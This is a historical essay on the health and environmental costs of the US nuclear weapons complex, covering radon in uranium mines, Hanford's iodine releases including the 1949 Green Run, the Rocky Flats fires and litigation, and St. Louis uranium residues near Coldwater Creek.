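The yearly exposure limit that took effect in 1971 is 4 working level months (WLM). A miner exposed to 10 working levels (WL) would have reached it in 68 hours. The Federal Radiation Council, which advised the president, estimated that about a quarter of underground miners worked at average levels above 10 WL in the late 1950s. Individual readings before 1955 reached several hundred WL.

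Figures for any one miner's exposure are rough. According to the National Academies' *Exposures to Miner Cohorts*, no rule required anyone to measure the air in the early years, so researchers mostly had to estimate exposure from readings in similar mines and each man's memory of where he had worked.

### What officials knew by 1951

Miners in the Ore Mountains, on the border between Germany and what is now the Czech Republic, had been dying young for centuries. In 1879 two researchers identified the disease killing them as a cancer in the chest. They reported that about 75 percent of the miners died of it, typically twenty years after starting work, according to ACHRE's *The Uranium Miners*. By 1932 both Germany and Czechoslovakia paid compensation for it as an occupational disease. Wilhelm Hueper, of the National Cancer Institute, reviewed this evidence in English in 1942 and pointed to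 radon as the likely cause.

Hueper's case had a gap, because the radiation dose from radon gas seemed too small to cause so much cancer. In 1951 William Bale, of the University of Rochester, and John Harley, of the AEC, showed that radon's daughters delivered most of the dose. Including them raised the estimated lung dose by a factor of 76. By then factories, laboratories and offices had followed an American standard of 10 picocuries of radon per liter of air for ten years. With the daughters fully built up, that is 0.1 WL, a hundredth of the level in the example above.

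The federal Public Health Service (PHS) began measuring the air in the mines in 1949. Duncan Holaday, the engineer who directed the survey, reported in February 1950 that radon in four mines on the Navajo reservation was "beyond all expectations" and called for controls as soon as possible. At a meeting in January 1951, PHS staff told the Atomic Energy Commission that the levels were probably high enough to injure miners and that ventilation could reduce them. The participants decided that it would be "unrealistic" to set a definite limit and recommended more research.

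### The price of fresh air

In the 1960s mining companies gave the Federal Radiation Council cost figures for 11 large underground mines, which together produced more than a fifth of the country's ore. The estimates cover ten years of ventilation for the whole group:

| Average level in the mines | Ten-year cost of ventilation |
|---|---|
| 10 WL (no effort to control radon) | $4.8 million |
| 2 WL | $11.8 million |
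| 1 WL | $19.3 million |

Lowering the average from 10 WL to 2 therefore cost an extra $7 million, or $700,000 a year. In 1965 the ore from the four main uranium states contained about $150 million worth of uranium. A fifth of that is $30 million, so the extra ventilation cost roughly 2 percent of the value of the uranium. Going from 2 WL to 1 cost more than going from 10 to 2, partly because the power needed to push air through a duct rises with the cube of the volume, so doubling the airflow takes eight times the power.

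These were big, profitable mines whose owners had planned for ventilation. At three other mines the cost per ton of ore was about one and a half times as high, and it may have been higher still in the hundreds of small seasonal mines. Colorado's deputy commissioner of mines reportedly said in 1960 that meeting a limit proposed in 1955 would force 98 percent of the mines to stop work. But that limit was about 1 WL, at the expensive end of the scale, and the difficulty of meeting it did not justify leaving a mine at 10 WL, let alone at several hundred.

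### Why nobody required it

In 1948 Merril Eisenbud, an industrial hygienist at the AEC's New York office, recommended that the AEC write health requirements into its contracts with mine operators. The office was doing the same for beryllium, a toxic metal used in bombs, after newspapers reported deaths among workers and neighbors of an Ohio plant. AEC headquarters rejected the idea for uranium, saying the law gave it no authority over mines, and moved uranium purchasing from New York to Washington. According to Eisenbud, the head of the New York office and many of the staff quit over the move.

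According to ACHRE, the essential difference between the beryllium and uranium cases was that beryllium made people ill soon after exposure and the press noticed, whereas the miners' cancers took more than a decade to appear.

The states had authority over the mines, but they had few inspectors and were slow to act. New Mexico began enforcing standards in 1958, and Colorado and Utah did little until the 1960s. According to Holaday, Arizona did nothing except take air samples. Uranium was also an important industry for these states, worth about half as much as their copper, lead and zinc combined. The mining companies sold to a single buyer that set the price, so without a rule or a higher price, any money they spent on fans came out of their profits. Eisenbud told an AEC advisory committee in January 1956 that if the price did not cover ventilation, "we will have to change the price." A colleague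 had just explained that the tentative decision was to "sit tight" and wait for the states.

Officials cited this divided jurisdiction in their defense, with some justification. The Atomic Energy Act covered uranium only after it left the ground, and ACHRE agreed that legal responsibility lay largely with the states. But the beryllium contracts had shown that a buyer could set conditions for a purchase without regulatory powers. In 1959 the AEC also decided that it could enforce safety rules in mines that it owned and leased to private operators. It had the Bureau of Mines inspect them and closed some sections until the operators fixed them. Radon levels in the leased mines improved dramatically within ten months.

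The other defense was scientific doubt, which was reasonable before 1951. After that, there was room to argue about whether the limit should be 1 WL or 2, but little doubt that the worst mines were dangerous. Nobody knew what level was safe. American miners also worked shorter hours than the Europeans had, and of 1,888 men whom the PHS identified in 1954, only 26 percent were still mining uranium six years later. Even in 1967 the Federal Radiation Council could not determine the risk below about 1,000 WLM, but a man working at 10 WL would pass that figure in eight and a half years, and a man working at 100 WL would pass it in less than one.

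The AEC also tried to keep the evidence from doctors. Hueper reported that in 1952 the director of the National Cancer Institute, at the request of the AEC's Shields Warren, ordered him to cut the European death rates from a talk to the Colorado Medical Society. Hueper refused to give the talk.

### The health study

PHS researchers had no right to enter a privately owned mine without the owner's permission. To get it, they agreed orally not to identify individual mines in their reports or "alarm the miners" by warning them of the hazard. They then examined the men periodically for more than twenty years, telling them only that this was a study of miners' health. A consent form from 1960 lists no risks. George Tutt, a Navajo miner quoted in *Once Upon a Mine*, recalled feeling fortunate to find work within walking distance. He said, "We were not told, 'Later on this will affect you in this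 way.'"

In June 1952 a press release about the first results opened by announcing no evidence of health damage from radioactivity. Few of the men had been mining for more than five years, and lung cancer takes at least ten to appear, so the finding could not show that the miners were safe from it. The report itself, which the PHS gave only to officials and companies, warned that conditions might seriously affect the workers' health. The first written federal warning to miners that ACHRE could find was a pamphlet from late 1959, which mentioned lung cancer but not how likely it was.

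Holaday testified in *Begay v. United States*, the miners' unsuccessful lawsuit, that he had needed to get the survey done but "knew perfectly well you were not doing the correct thing". The argument for the bargain is that there would have been no study without it, and the study eventually produced the evidence for a federal limit. Some members of ACHRE thought the PHS should have refused the condition even if that meant losing the research. Others would have accepted it and then broken the promise once the danger was clear. A federal regulation in force from 1951 allowed this in cases of grave danger to public health.

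The argument from access is weaker than it looks, because researchers could enter mines on federal and Navajo land without such a promise. It also does not explain the silence of the 1950s. Once the PHS knew that the mines were dangerous and that fans would help, more years of observation mainly refined the estimate of how many men a given exposure would kill. The better estimate was useful for setting an exposure limit, and later for judging the risk of radon in basements, but the men in the study needed a warning much sooner.

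### The deaths

In 1960 the Public Health Service told the governors of the mining states that white miners had at least four and a half times the expected number of lung cancers. A later analysis followed 1,981 white miners who had started before July 1955. Among those with more than 840 working level months of radon exposure, 24 died of lung cancer, when about 2 deaths were expected. Among those with less exposure, 10 died of it, when about 3 deaths were expected.

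ACHRE reports 410 lung cancer deaths by 1990 among the roughly 4,100 men in the study, compared with about 75 expected. NIOSH, the federal institute for workplace health, reports 371 lung cancer deaths among 3,238 white miners, compared with about 64 expected, and 34 among 757 non-white miners, nearly all Navajo, compared with about 10 expected. Another 41 white miners died of dust diseases such as silicosis, compared with fewer than 2 expected. Fans would have prevented some of these deaths too, since they clear dust as well as radon.

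Many of the white miners smoked, but smoking cannot account for these figures. *Radon exposure and lung cancer* gives results for men in the study who had never smoked. Those with less than 120 WLM died of lung cancer at a quarter of the rate of the region's general population, which included smokers, while those with more than 1,000 WLM died at 6.3 times that rate. The Navajo miners smoked much less than the white miners, which is probably why fewer of them died. The early results, from 1960 and 1967, covered only white miners, for whom the PHS had comparison figures.

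The miners' risk of lung cancer remained high long after they left the mines. *Radon Exposure and Mortality Among White and American Indian Uranium Miners* (2009) added 209 lung cancer deaths to the count. From 1991 to 2005, the lung cancer death rate was still about four times normal among the white miners and more than three times normal among the American Indian miners.

The study covers only men who volunteered for an examination by 1960, so it leaves out many miners. McCumber (2026), in *Toxic waste plagues Navaho tribal lands 40 years after uranium mining ended*, writes that mining killed hundreds of Navajo miners. The study's count of about 24 extra lung cancer deaths among 757 men does not establish that figure, but the figure is plausible because thousands of Navajos worked in the mines and the count leaves out those who died of dust disease or after 1990.

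Earlier ventilation would probably have prevented most of the 335 or so extra lung cancer deaths in the study group. The number of men underground rose from 916 in 1954 to 4,908 in 1960, which means much of the exposure came after the 1951 meeting. If risk rises in proportion to exposure, cutting radon decay products in a mine from 10 working levels to 2 prevents four-fifths of the extra cancers.

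### The federal limit

Labor Secretary Willard Wirtz announced the first enforceable federal standard in 1967, after what he called "seventeen years of debate and discussions". The limit was 0.3 WL, or about 3.5 WLM over a working year. Wirtz used a 1936 law on working conditions under government contracts. It was debatable whether the law covered privately owned mines, which may be why nobody had used it before.

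In September of that year the Federal Radiation Council, on which both Wirtz and the AEC's chairman sat, recommended a limit more than three times as high, 12 WLM a year. It argued that 1 WL might be physically impossible to maintain in every part of a mine at all times. By then, average levels above 10 WL had almost disappeared. The limit of 4 WLM a year, close to the figure Wirtz had first announced, took effect in 1971, more than ten years after underground employment had peaked.

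### Church Rock and the abandoned mines

Mills crush uranium ore and extract the uranium with chemicals, leaving a sandy waste called tailings that still contains most of the ore's radium. On July 16, 1979, an earth dam broke at the United Nuclear Corporation's mill near Church Rock, New Mexico, releasing 1,100 tons of tailings and about 94 million gallons of radioactive water. The water ran down the Rio Puerco through Gallup and into Arizona. New Mexico History's *Church Rock Tailings Spill* cites a federal measurement of 6,000 times the allowable level in the river.

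Four years later, a state report called the spill's effects on people and the environment "quite limited", according to an article reproduced in Social History for Every Classroom's *Uranium Spill Still Worries Navajos* (1983). Navajos along the river told the reporter that they still could not return to living by farming and herding. Both accounts could be true, because a brief surge of contaminated water may cause few illnesses and still leave families unable to trust the river their animals drink from.

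Companies took nearly 30 million tons of ore from Navajo land before mining ended there in 1986, and about 500 abandoned mines remain. In *What The Mines Left Behind*, Wild (2026) describes the family of Howard Billiman, a miner who came home covered in yellow dust that got onto the children and the cooking pots. He died of stomach cancer in 2001, and his children blame uranium for their own illnesses as well. It is hard to know whether they are right. *Updated cancer mortality among uranium miners on the Colorado Plateau* (Schubauer-Berigan, Bertke and colleagues, 2025) found a clear link with radon only for cancers of the lung and pancreas. But radon in a mine is a different hazard from uranium dust in a house, and researchers have studied the miners far more than their families.

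Native News Online reports that a 2025 law extended federal compensation to people who mined as late as 1990, but most of the waste is still there. In *New repository, techniques, resources and oversight hold keys to mining waste cleanup*, McCumber (2026) puts the volume at roughly 16 million cubic yards and says there are too few affordable places to take it. Radium has a half-life of 1,600 years, so the heaps will give off radon for millennia. Demand for uranium is rising again, partly to power data centers for AI.

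## Hanford and the deliberate release of 1949

Some of the uranium from the mines went to Hanford, in southeastern Washington State, where the United States made most of its plutonium. General Groves chose the site in 1942 because the Columbia River could cool the reactors and few people lived nearby. For years iodine-131 drifted from the plant's stacks over farms whose owners knew nothing about it. Most of it escaped in 1945, when production was rushed. The best-known release came in 1949, when operators deliberately bypassed the plant's controls for a night so that the Air Force could practice detecting Soviet plutonium plants.

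### Making plutonium

Operators loaded slugs of uranium metal into a reactor, where neutrons from splitting atoms turned a little of the uranium-238, the common form, into plutonium-239. They pushed the slugs out, let them cool, and sent them to a separation plant, where workers dissolved them in acid and extracted the plutonium. Most of the radioactive waste stayed in the acid, which went into underground tanks. Radioactive iodine escaped as a gas through a tall stack and settled on pastures, where it got into milk as the Nevada fallout did.

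"Cooling" the fuel mainly means waiting for its radioactivity to fade. For iodine-131, with its half-life of eight days:

fraction left = (1/2)^(days ÷ 8)

after 16 days: (1/2)^2 = 1/4

after 90 days: (1/2)^11.25 = about 1/2,400

Fuel that has cooled for only 16 days therefore holds about 600 times as much iodine-131 as the same fuel after 90. Almost no plutonium decays during the longer wait, because its half-life is 24,000 years. Waiting delays the first delivery by some weeks and takes up storage space, but it doesn't slow production after that. The delay mattered in early 1945 to people who wanted a bomb as soon as possible, but it is harder to see why it mattered after the war.

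### The routine releases

Hanford released nearly 685,000 curies of radioactive iodine from 1944 through 1947, according to ACHRE. *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a fact sheet from GAO, Congress's investigative arm, reports releases of over 45,000 curies a month during 1945. At that rate, 1945 accounts for almost four-fifths of the total, and if the rate was steady, about 200,000 curies escaped that year after Japan surrendered.

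The AEC took over in 1947, and its advisers quickly told it that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate." Hanford began cooling its fuel longer, commonly for 90 to 100 days by 1949. In 1948 it also began washing the exhaust gas with scrubbers, which removed an estimated 90 percent of the remaining iodine. By 1949 daily emissions had fallen to a thousandth of their wartime peak. The Health Physics Society's *Society News Archive* (2004) gives a total of 740,000 curies for 1944 to 1957, so more than nine-tenths of that total had escaped by the end of 1947.

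The AEC did much better here than it did with the uranium miners in the same years. It owned Hanford, so it could not leave the problem to the states. Its own safety staff were on site pressing for the change, and the remedy was mostly a matter of waiting.

The AEC told the neighbors nothing, and the secrecy covered much more than the plant's design. In 1946 Karl Herde, a Hanford biologist, toured farms along the Yakima River with two security agents who introduced him as Dr. George Herd of the Department of Agriculture. He pretended to be testing a device that measured the "health and vigor" of livestock. When the farmers looked away, he held it to the animals' throats to measure the iodine in their thyroids.

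The reactors also contaminated the Columbia River, because cooling water ran through them once and went straight back into it. The doses from the river were much smaller than those from the early iodine. Still, in 1954 Herbert Parker, who ran Hanford, warned that it might be necessary to close parts of the river to public fishing. Officials worried about the public reaction and that the figures would reveal how much plutonium Hanford was making. They published no numbers and no warning about the fish until many years later.

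### The Green Run

In September 1949 Jack Healy, who worked in radiation safety at Hanford, noticed odd readings from an air filter he had set up on a nearby mountain. The radioactivity was fading quickly, which suggested a recent nuclear explosion. It was fallout from the first Soviet test. The Air Force now wanted to know how much plutonium the Soviet Union was producing, and thought instruments might detect gases from a plant like the one at Mayak, in the Urals.

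Earlier that year, its crews had tried to track Hanford's own gases but lost them within two miles because the plant's controls were working. On October 25, officials from the Air Force, the AEC and General Electric, which operated Hanford, agreed to produce a stronger plume by dissolving fuel that had cooled for only 16 days and leaving the scrubbers off. Engineers called such fuel "green", which gave the experiment its name. GAO adds that the short cooling time was meant to imitate Soviet operators, whom the planners presumed to be less careful.

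At 8 p.m. on December 2, workers began dissolving two tons of fuel, about 1,000 slugs. Iodine left the stack from around nine that evening until noon the next day. The planners had predicted a release of about 4,000 curies. In their secret report the following spring, Healy and a colleague estimated the actual release at about 7,800 curies.

That figure was shaky. Their main measurement of the iodine had come out a hundred times lower than they expected, so they discarded it and relied on liquid that had condensed in a sampling pipe. Maurice Robkin, a nuclear engineer, reworked the problem in a 1992 paper reprinted in the Technical Steering Panel's *Source Term Subcommittee*. He started with xenon, another gas in the fuel, which the team had measured every 15 minutes or so. After he corrected their calibration, the xenon came to 16,000 curies. The fuel held about 0.8 curies of iodine for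 each curie of xenon, and he took 85 percent of the iodine to have escaped:

16,000 × 0.8 × 0.85 = about 11,000 curies

A document found later lowered the estimate to about 9,000 curies, with a 95 percent range of 3,600 to 14,400. The same fuel would have released one or two curies if it had cooled for 90 days and the scrubbers had been on.

### The weather and the plume

The plan called for clear, dry weather, a light wind from the west or southwest, and a layer of warm air above to keep the plume low but off the ground. The operators went ahead although the weather did not meet these conditions. The plume hung over the area for several days until a storm carried it north-northeast, and much more iodine settled near the plant than expected.

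People who were there disagreed about who was responsible. Healy recalled making the decision himself, under no pressure. Another official told GAO that the AEC had not wanted to proceed and that the Air Force had insisted. Gamertsfelder, a Hanford employee quoted in Gizmodo, also remembered reluctance: "we didn't want the release to be done then."

An aircraft detected the gas more than 100 miles away. The iodine reached plants from Kettle Falls, near the Canadian border, to Klamath Falls, near California, according to the National Park Service's *The Green Run*. Some readings on vegetation were 400 times the level Hanford considered safe for permanent grazing by livestock, and some animals' thyroids held 80 times the permitted concentration. These limits were for lasting contamination, whereas this iodine would be nearly gone in two or three months. Still, vegetation in Richland, the town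 next to Hanford, had up to 800 picocuries per gram, while federal guidance from 1990 suggests keeping food off the market at 50.

The health effects were probably very small. ACHRE expected 0.04 fatal cancers among the 30,000 people exposed, or a 4 percent chance that the Green Run killed anyone. ACHRE's staff memo *An Analysis of the Green Run* (1994) puts the highest thyroid dose at 188 millirem, roughly a thousandth of Harold Knapp's estimate for infants in St. George after the Harry test. The season probably limited exposure through milk, since cows eat mostly stored feed in December.

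The planners could not take credit for this, because in 1949 nobody had worked out that milk was the main route to people. Healy later said that Parker would have objected strongly if he had known. But the planners did know that grazing animals took up iodine, because Herde had measured it in cattle three years earlier. In his report for the month, Parker called the risk "negligible" but wrote that his safety staff "would resist a proposed repetition of the tests."

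### What the Air Force got

Healy's report estimated that the aircraft could have followed the gas up to ten times as far in good weather. That would not have helped much, because a plutonium plant gives off too little gas to detect from outside Soviet airspace, and flying inside it was dangerous. The ground measurements may have been more useful to agents in the Soviet Union. But ACHRE found no mention of the Green Run in the Air Force's classified histories of atomic intelligence. A 1952 AEC report on how to detect plutonium plants mentioned it only in a list of past uses of a certain instrument, and otherwise relied on Hanford's routine surveys.

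The case for the release is that officials could not have known this in advance. The Soviet Union had just tested a bomb years before many Americans expected it, and Hanford was the only American plant large enough for a realistic trial. ACHRE accepted that the purpose had to be secret, because the Soviet Union might otherwise have hidden its emissions. But Hanford could have told people to stay indoors and keep their animals on stored feed without mentioning the Air Force. ACHRE felt unable to judge whether such a warning would have endangered security. Hanford's greater difficulty was probably that any warning would have led to questions about the previous five years, when it had released about eighty times as much iodine.

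### Nineteen thousand pages

The Green Run stayed secret until February 1986. Local activists had been asking what Hanford had released, and its manager, Michael Lawrence, responded by making public 19,000 pages of old documents. Reporters and residents who read them found references to a "Green Run" and requested the full report. The government declassified most of it in 1989, but the Air Force kept several passages secret. GAO's investigators read those passages and found no sign that the test was a trial of radiation as a weapon or an experiment on people.

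Senator John Glenn had asked GAO whether there were other such cases. GAO found twelve, and further searches by the Defense and Energy departments raised the number to several hundred. Most were tests of bomb components at Los Alamos that scattered radioactive lanthanum. Another 65 were trials of radiological weapons at Dugway, in the Utah desert, where the army spread 13,000 curies of radioactive tantalum on the ground. Joseph Hamilton, who chaired the safety panel for those trials, worried that uranium prospectors would find the site with Geiger counters, and called it "imperative" to keep them from surveying the site. He also proposed announcing the tests, but officials refused.

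### Reconstructing the doses

Scientists also used the documents to estimate how much radiation people had received. A panel of outside experts directed the work, and the Pacific Northwest Laboratory did most of the calculations. The researchers first worked out how much iodine had left the stacks, using records of how long each batch of fuel had spent in the reactors, when it was removed, and when the plants dissolved it. They started with monthly averages, but the wind changes direction within hours, so they had to calculate the releases from 1944 to 1949 hour by hour.

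The researchers then used weather records to estimate where the iodine had settled, and models of pastures, cows and milk deliveries to estimate how much of it reached people's food. Because many of the numbers were uncertain, they ran the calculation 100 times, each time with a different set of plausible values, which gave each person 100 possible doses. The few measurements that survive from the period mostly agree with the models to within a factor of two or three.

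### The thyroid study

In 1988 Congress ordered a study of whether the iodine had made people ill. The *Hanford Thyroid Disease Study Final Report* (Davis, Kopecky and colleagues, 2002) describes how the team used birth records to choose 5,199 people born between 1940 and 1946 in seven Washington counties. Some of the counties were downwind of Hanford, and others were far enough away to have received very little iodine. The people chosen had been small children, or not yet born, when the releases peaked. Half a century later, the team accounted for 94 percent of them and examined 3,447. Two doctors separately felt each person's neck without knowing the dose. Everyone had an ultrasound scan, and nearly everyone had a blood test. Where possible, interviewers asked a parent or other close relative how much milk each person had drunk as a child and where it came from.

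*Hypothyroidism after radiation exposure*, a review article, gives the average estimated thyroid dose as 17 rad and the highest as 282 rad. Thyroid disease of every type studied, including cancer, benign lumps and underactive thyroid, was no more common among people with high doses than among people with low ones. The CDC, which had commissioned the study, announced that the risk was "about the same regardless of the radiation dose" (CDC 2002).

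The main criticism concerned statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists. The investigators put theirs above 90 percent for many of the diseases. CDC asked for an outside review of the draft, and the National Academies' *Review of the HTDS Draft Final Report* praised the fieldwork but found this figure too high, "perhaps substantially", because the power calculation ignored errors in estimating how much milk participants had drunk as children. Parents were recalling a toddler's diet from 40 or 50 years before, and 38 percent of participants had no parent or other relative to ask. If some heavy milk drinkers are placed in the low-dose group and some light drinkers in the high-dose group, any real difference between the groups shrinks. The reviewers also noticed that thyroid disease was more common in the low-dose counties, perhaps for reasons unrelated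 to Hanford, which could have hidden an increase in disease with dose.

The number of cancers was small. On the team's assumptions, about 34 participants would have had thyroid cancer, 19 of whom would have developed it anyway and 15 because of Hanford. The 20 cases reported in the draft seem to be strong evidence against the extra 15, though the figure of 19 is uncertain because such a thorough examination detects small cancers that would otherwise go unnoticed for years. Comparing participants with high and low doses avoids this problem, but only 14 of the 20 people with cancer had a dose estimate.

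The final report considered how uncertain doses affected the study's statistical power. Leaving out the low-dose northern counties did not change the overall finding. Scott Davis, who led the research, said in HealthDay's *No Cancer Link to Nuclear Site Found* that the study had enough power to detect effects of the size expected from these doses.

The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments estimated that releases in Hanford's early years would have caused about 1.6 thyroid cancers among 3,200 exposed people. That is a tenth of the number assumed in the design of the Hanford Thyroid Disease Study, and too few for a study of that size to detect. The National Academies reviewers concluded that the data excluded large effects but not small ones, which seems right. Hanford probably did not cause widespread thyroid disease, but it may well have caused some cancers.

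Many residents did not believe the result. Tom Bailie, who farmed near the plant, had told ACHRE in 1994 about a "death mile" where, he said, every family had thyroid problems, handicapped children or cancer. ACHRE doubted that any federally funded study could convince him after forty years of secrecy. The release of the draft increased the distrust, because the investigators overstated their certainty and the *New York Times* had the findings before most residents did.

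### The tanks

The iodine that escaped in 1945 was practically gone by the following spring. The rest of the waste is still at Hanford. During the war, the site's managers treated iodine as the urgent problem because they thought they could store the other wastes and deal with them later. About 56 million gallons ended up in 177 underground tanks, dozens of which have probably leaked. In August 2026, Seattle DJC's *Hanford completes 24th tank waste retrieval* reported that crews had emptied a 24th tank.

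The long-standing plan is to vitrify the waste by melting it with glass-forming minerals and letting it harden in steel containers. In September 2025, the Washington State Department of Ecology's *Cleanup Catchup* (2025) described one of the last tests before real waste went into the melters. The plant began turning waste into glass that October, but it handles only the less radioactive part. The Energy Department now also wants to mix some waste into grout, a kind of cement that is cheaper and quicker to make than glass but holds some contaminants less securely. Public comment on permits for this "dual path" ran until October 9, 2026, according to the Hanford Site's *Event Calendar*.

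The state calculates that Hanford needed $6.15 billion in 2026 to meet its legal deadlines and will need $6.76 billion in 2027. If Congress provides about that much every year, the work should end by 2086. Sixty years at the 2026 level would cost about $370 billion. GAO's *Nuclear Waste* (October 2026) puts the cost for all the country's nuclear cleanup sites at up to $840 billion, with an end date as late as 2100.

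Hanford made plutonium for 43 years, until 1987. The cleanup began in 1989 and, even on the state's schedule, will take more than twice as long.

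## Rocky Flats and the St. Louis waste

The federal government owned Hanford and hired private companies to run it. Most of the weapons complex (the mines, mills, reactors, factories and waste sites that made American nuclear weapons) worked the same way. Hanford was remote, but other sites were in or near cities. Rocky Flats, where Dow Chemical and later Rockwell International shaped plutonium, was 16 miles from downtown Denver. Mallinckrodt Chemical Works refined uranium in the middle of St. Louis and stored the residues beside a creek in the suburbs. In both places, the neighbors learned of the contamination years after the companies and the government did, and taxpayers have paid much of the cost.

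### How plutonium burns

Rocky Flats made pits, the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. In a hydrogen bomb the exploding pit sets off the fusion stage, so pits are also called triggers. According to a Department of Energy guide to the plant's records, the AEC liked the site because it was dry, building there would displace few people, and it had "attractive environs" for skilled workers. The site was also on a windy plateau, usually upwind of Denver's suburbs. The plant opened in 1952, and housing spread toward it for the next four decades.

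Workers machined the metal inside gloveboxes, sealed cabinets that they reached into through built-in gloves. Plutonium emits alpha particles, like the radon daughters in the mines, so the main danger is breathing it in as dust. Fire makes exactly that kind of dust. The metal combines with oxygen to form a powdery oxide and gives off heat as it does so. A solid lump oxidizes slowly and loses the heat. But the reaction happens only at the surface, and cutting metal up creates more surface. If a cube one centimeter across becomes a million cubes a tenth of a millimeter across, the total surface grows a hundredfold:

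1,000,000 × 6 × (0.01 cm)² = 600 cm², compared with 6 cm² for the original cube

Shavings and scraps can therefore heat up until they ignite without a spark.

Firefighters also had reason to fear using water. Water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split plutonium more readily, so soaking a large enough pile of plutonium can start a chain reaction that releases a burst of radiation and kills people nearby.

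### The fires of 1957 and 1969

On September 11, 1957, plutonium caught fire in a glovebox. Carbon dioxide did not put it out, and the firefighters eventually risked using water, which worked. By then the fire had reached the flammable filters that cleaned the building's exhaust, and smoke carrying plutonium went up the stack.

The second big fire broke out on May 11, 1969, and spread along a line of connected gloveboxes. Some of the fuel was plastic and pressed-wood shielding that the plant had installed to protect workers from radiation. Firefighters again used water, again without causing a chain reaction, and narrowly kept the fire from breaking through the roof. Much less plutonium escaped than in 1957, but a hole in the roof could have spread it over the suburbs.

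The 1969 fire was too large to hide, and it led outsiders to check what had escaped. Edward Martell, a radiochemist who worked in nearby Boulder, took soil samples with Stewart Poet and reported in 1970 that there was plutonium beyond the plant's fence. The AEC sent two of its own scientists, P. W. Krey and E. P. Hardy, to test the claim. They "more than confirmed" it and mapped the contamination, according to Rocky Flats Nuclear Guardianship, a campaign group. Most of the plutonium had come from leaking drums of contaminated oil that the plant kept outdoors, rather than from a fire. The wind had blown the contaminated soil east.

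Plutonium in the soil does not establish that anyone became ill. In the 1990s Colorado's health department commissioned a reconstruction of the releases, much like the one at Hanford. The study concluded that the risks to the public had been low, High Country News reported. The Energy Department paid for the work, which may make some residents doubt it, but RAC, the firm that carried it out, says a panel that included community members oversaw it. The study estimated doses and did not count illnesses. John Till, who led the study, argued that looking only for disease may miss a real effect because other causes mask it.

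### The raid and the sealed report

The FBI began investigating possible environmental crimes at the plant in 1987 and raided it in June 1989, although another part of the federal government owned it. A special grand jury, the panel of citizens that decides whether to bring federal charges, sat for two and a half years and heard more than 100 witnesses. In March 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to five felonies and five misdemeanors and agreed to pay $18.5 million (Hartz 2006, *In re Special Grand Jury 89-2*). Westword's *The Other Jury* notes that this was less than the bonuses the government had paid Rockwell for its work at the plant. The deal also protected the company's employees from individual indictments.

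The jurors wanted to go further and drafted charges against current and former employees of both Rockwell and the Energy Department. They also wrote a report on their findings. The U.S. Attorney refused to sign the indictments because he thought the cases against individuals would not stand up legally. Chief Judge Sherman Finesilver then kept the report sealed.

Finesilver explained in *In Re Grand Jury Proceedings* (1993) that the law allows grand jury reports only in narrow circumstances, mainly involving organized crime, and that this one accused identifiable people without enough evidence. People who never face trial have no chance to clear their names. But he regretted that the jurors had not written a report he could release, and he ordered the government to prepare an edited version. The court published it in January 1993 with heavy cuts. Westword had already printed parts of a leaked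 draft, which described an "ongoing criminal enterprise" at the plant.

The judge's legal reasons were respectable, and the jurors may have been wrong about the individuals, but hardly anyone could check. The plea avoided a trial, where prosecutors would have had to present their evidence in public. Eighteen jurors asked in 1996 for permission to speak about what they had seen. Eight years later, the trial court decided that it had no power to rule on the request, and in 2006 the appeals court told it to reconsider. The Associated Press's *U.S. Can't Find Files On Investigation Into Rocky Flats Nuclear Weapons Plant* reported in 2019 that the Justice Department had lost track of more than 60 boxes of the evidence.

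### Why the taxpayer paid

In 1990 nearby landowners sued Dow and Rockwell, arguing that plutonium had lowered the value of their property. They won a $554 million jury verdict in February 2006, according to their lawyers, Berger Montague. With interest, the 2008 judgment came to $925 million, according to Claims Journal's *Former Rocky Flats Contractors Ordered to Pay $925 Million* (2008). An appeals court threw it out because the judge's instructions had let the jury count too much as damage. A later ruling revived part of the case, and in May 2016 the companies settled for $375 million, or about $25,000 for each of roughly 15,000 owners before legal fees. Many of the owners had died by then, according to CBS News' *Rocky Flats Reaches $375 Million Settlement*.

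Courthouse News reported that Rockwell was liable for $244 million and Dow for $131 million. Rockwell Automation, a successor company, said in *Rocky Flats Case Settled* (2016) that it expected to be reimbursed for its share. The Energy Department did make the payments, in the last week of the Obama administration, according to The Weekly Standard's *Obama Administration Paid $375M Settlement to Dow, Boeing in Its Final Week*. Boeing was involved because it had bought much of the old Rockwell.

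The reason is indemnification, a promise by one party to cover another's legal liabilities. A bad accident at a plutonium plant could bankrupt almost any company, and no insurer would cover the whole risk (a similar doubt now arises about AI companies). The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 let the government hire contractors anyway by agreeing to pay the public's claims from a nuclear accident. If an injured neighbor sues, the contractor defends the case and the Treasury pays any judgment or settlement. An official told The Weekly Standard that the Rocky Flats payment came from this "statutory obligation". Criminal fines are separate. The government also paid for the cleanup, which took 16 years and cost $7 billion.

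### Residues beside Coldwater Creek

In St. Louis the AEC did the opposite and sold its waste. Mallinckrodt had begun refining uranium downtown in 1942, and some of its uranium was used in the first sustained chain reaction, in Chicago that December. Refining, like milling, leaves most of the radium in the residues. From 1946 trucks carried these to a site by the city's airport, next to Coldwater Creek. According to The Missouri Independent's *Records reveal 75 years of government downplaying, ignoring risks* (2023), waste sometimes fell onto public roads, and one worker with a shovel and broom put it back on a truck.

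The article drew on thousands of pages of government records, which give a fairly clear account of who knew what:

- A Mallinckrodt memo of August 1949 warned that steel drums of K-65, a highly radioactive residue, were deteriorating near the creek. The company decided not to repack it, because handling it would put workers in considerable danger and the threat to the creek was less "serious and immediate".
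- In 1965 a government report found "some minor contamination" in the creek from uncovered mounds 20 feet high, but called the levels acceptable.
- In 1976 scientists from Oak Ridge, a federal laboratory, found contaminated runoff and raised levels of radioactive material in the creek's sediment. The water itself was within the limits, as MuckRock, which worked on the investigation, notes.
- The public did not learn of the 1976 findings until 1990.

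Mallinckrodt's 1949 decision is easy to defend as a way to protect its workers that month, but leaving waste in the open for years afterward is much harder to justify. A 1960 photograph shows rusting drums of residue still near the creek.

Some of the coverage overstates the danger in 1976. An expert consulted by the reporters estimated the dose at the airport site at up to 8.8 mSv a year, about three times what an American receives from natural sources, and called such doses "deadly". On the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, a year of exposure at that level would cause cancer in about one person in 1,100, and nobody lived on the site. The risk to children who played in the creek for years was harder to estimate, because they could swallow or breathe in the sediment and nobody had measured how much they took in.

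### The sale and the landfill

The AEC expected to get rid of more than 100,000 tons of residues at no cost. A Chicago company borrowed $2.5 million to buy them in 1966, hoping to extract copper, nickel and cobalt, but soon went bankrupt. Its lender bought the residues at auction for $800,000 and sold them to the Cotter Corporation, which shipped the valuable part to Colorado. By then most of the waste had been moved to another open site nearby, along the same creek.

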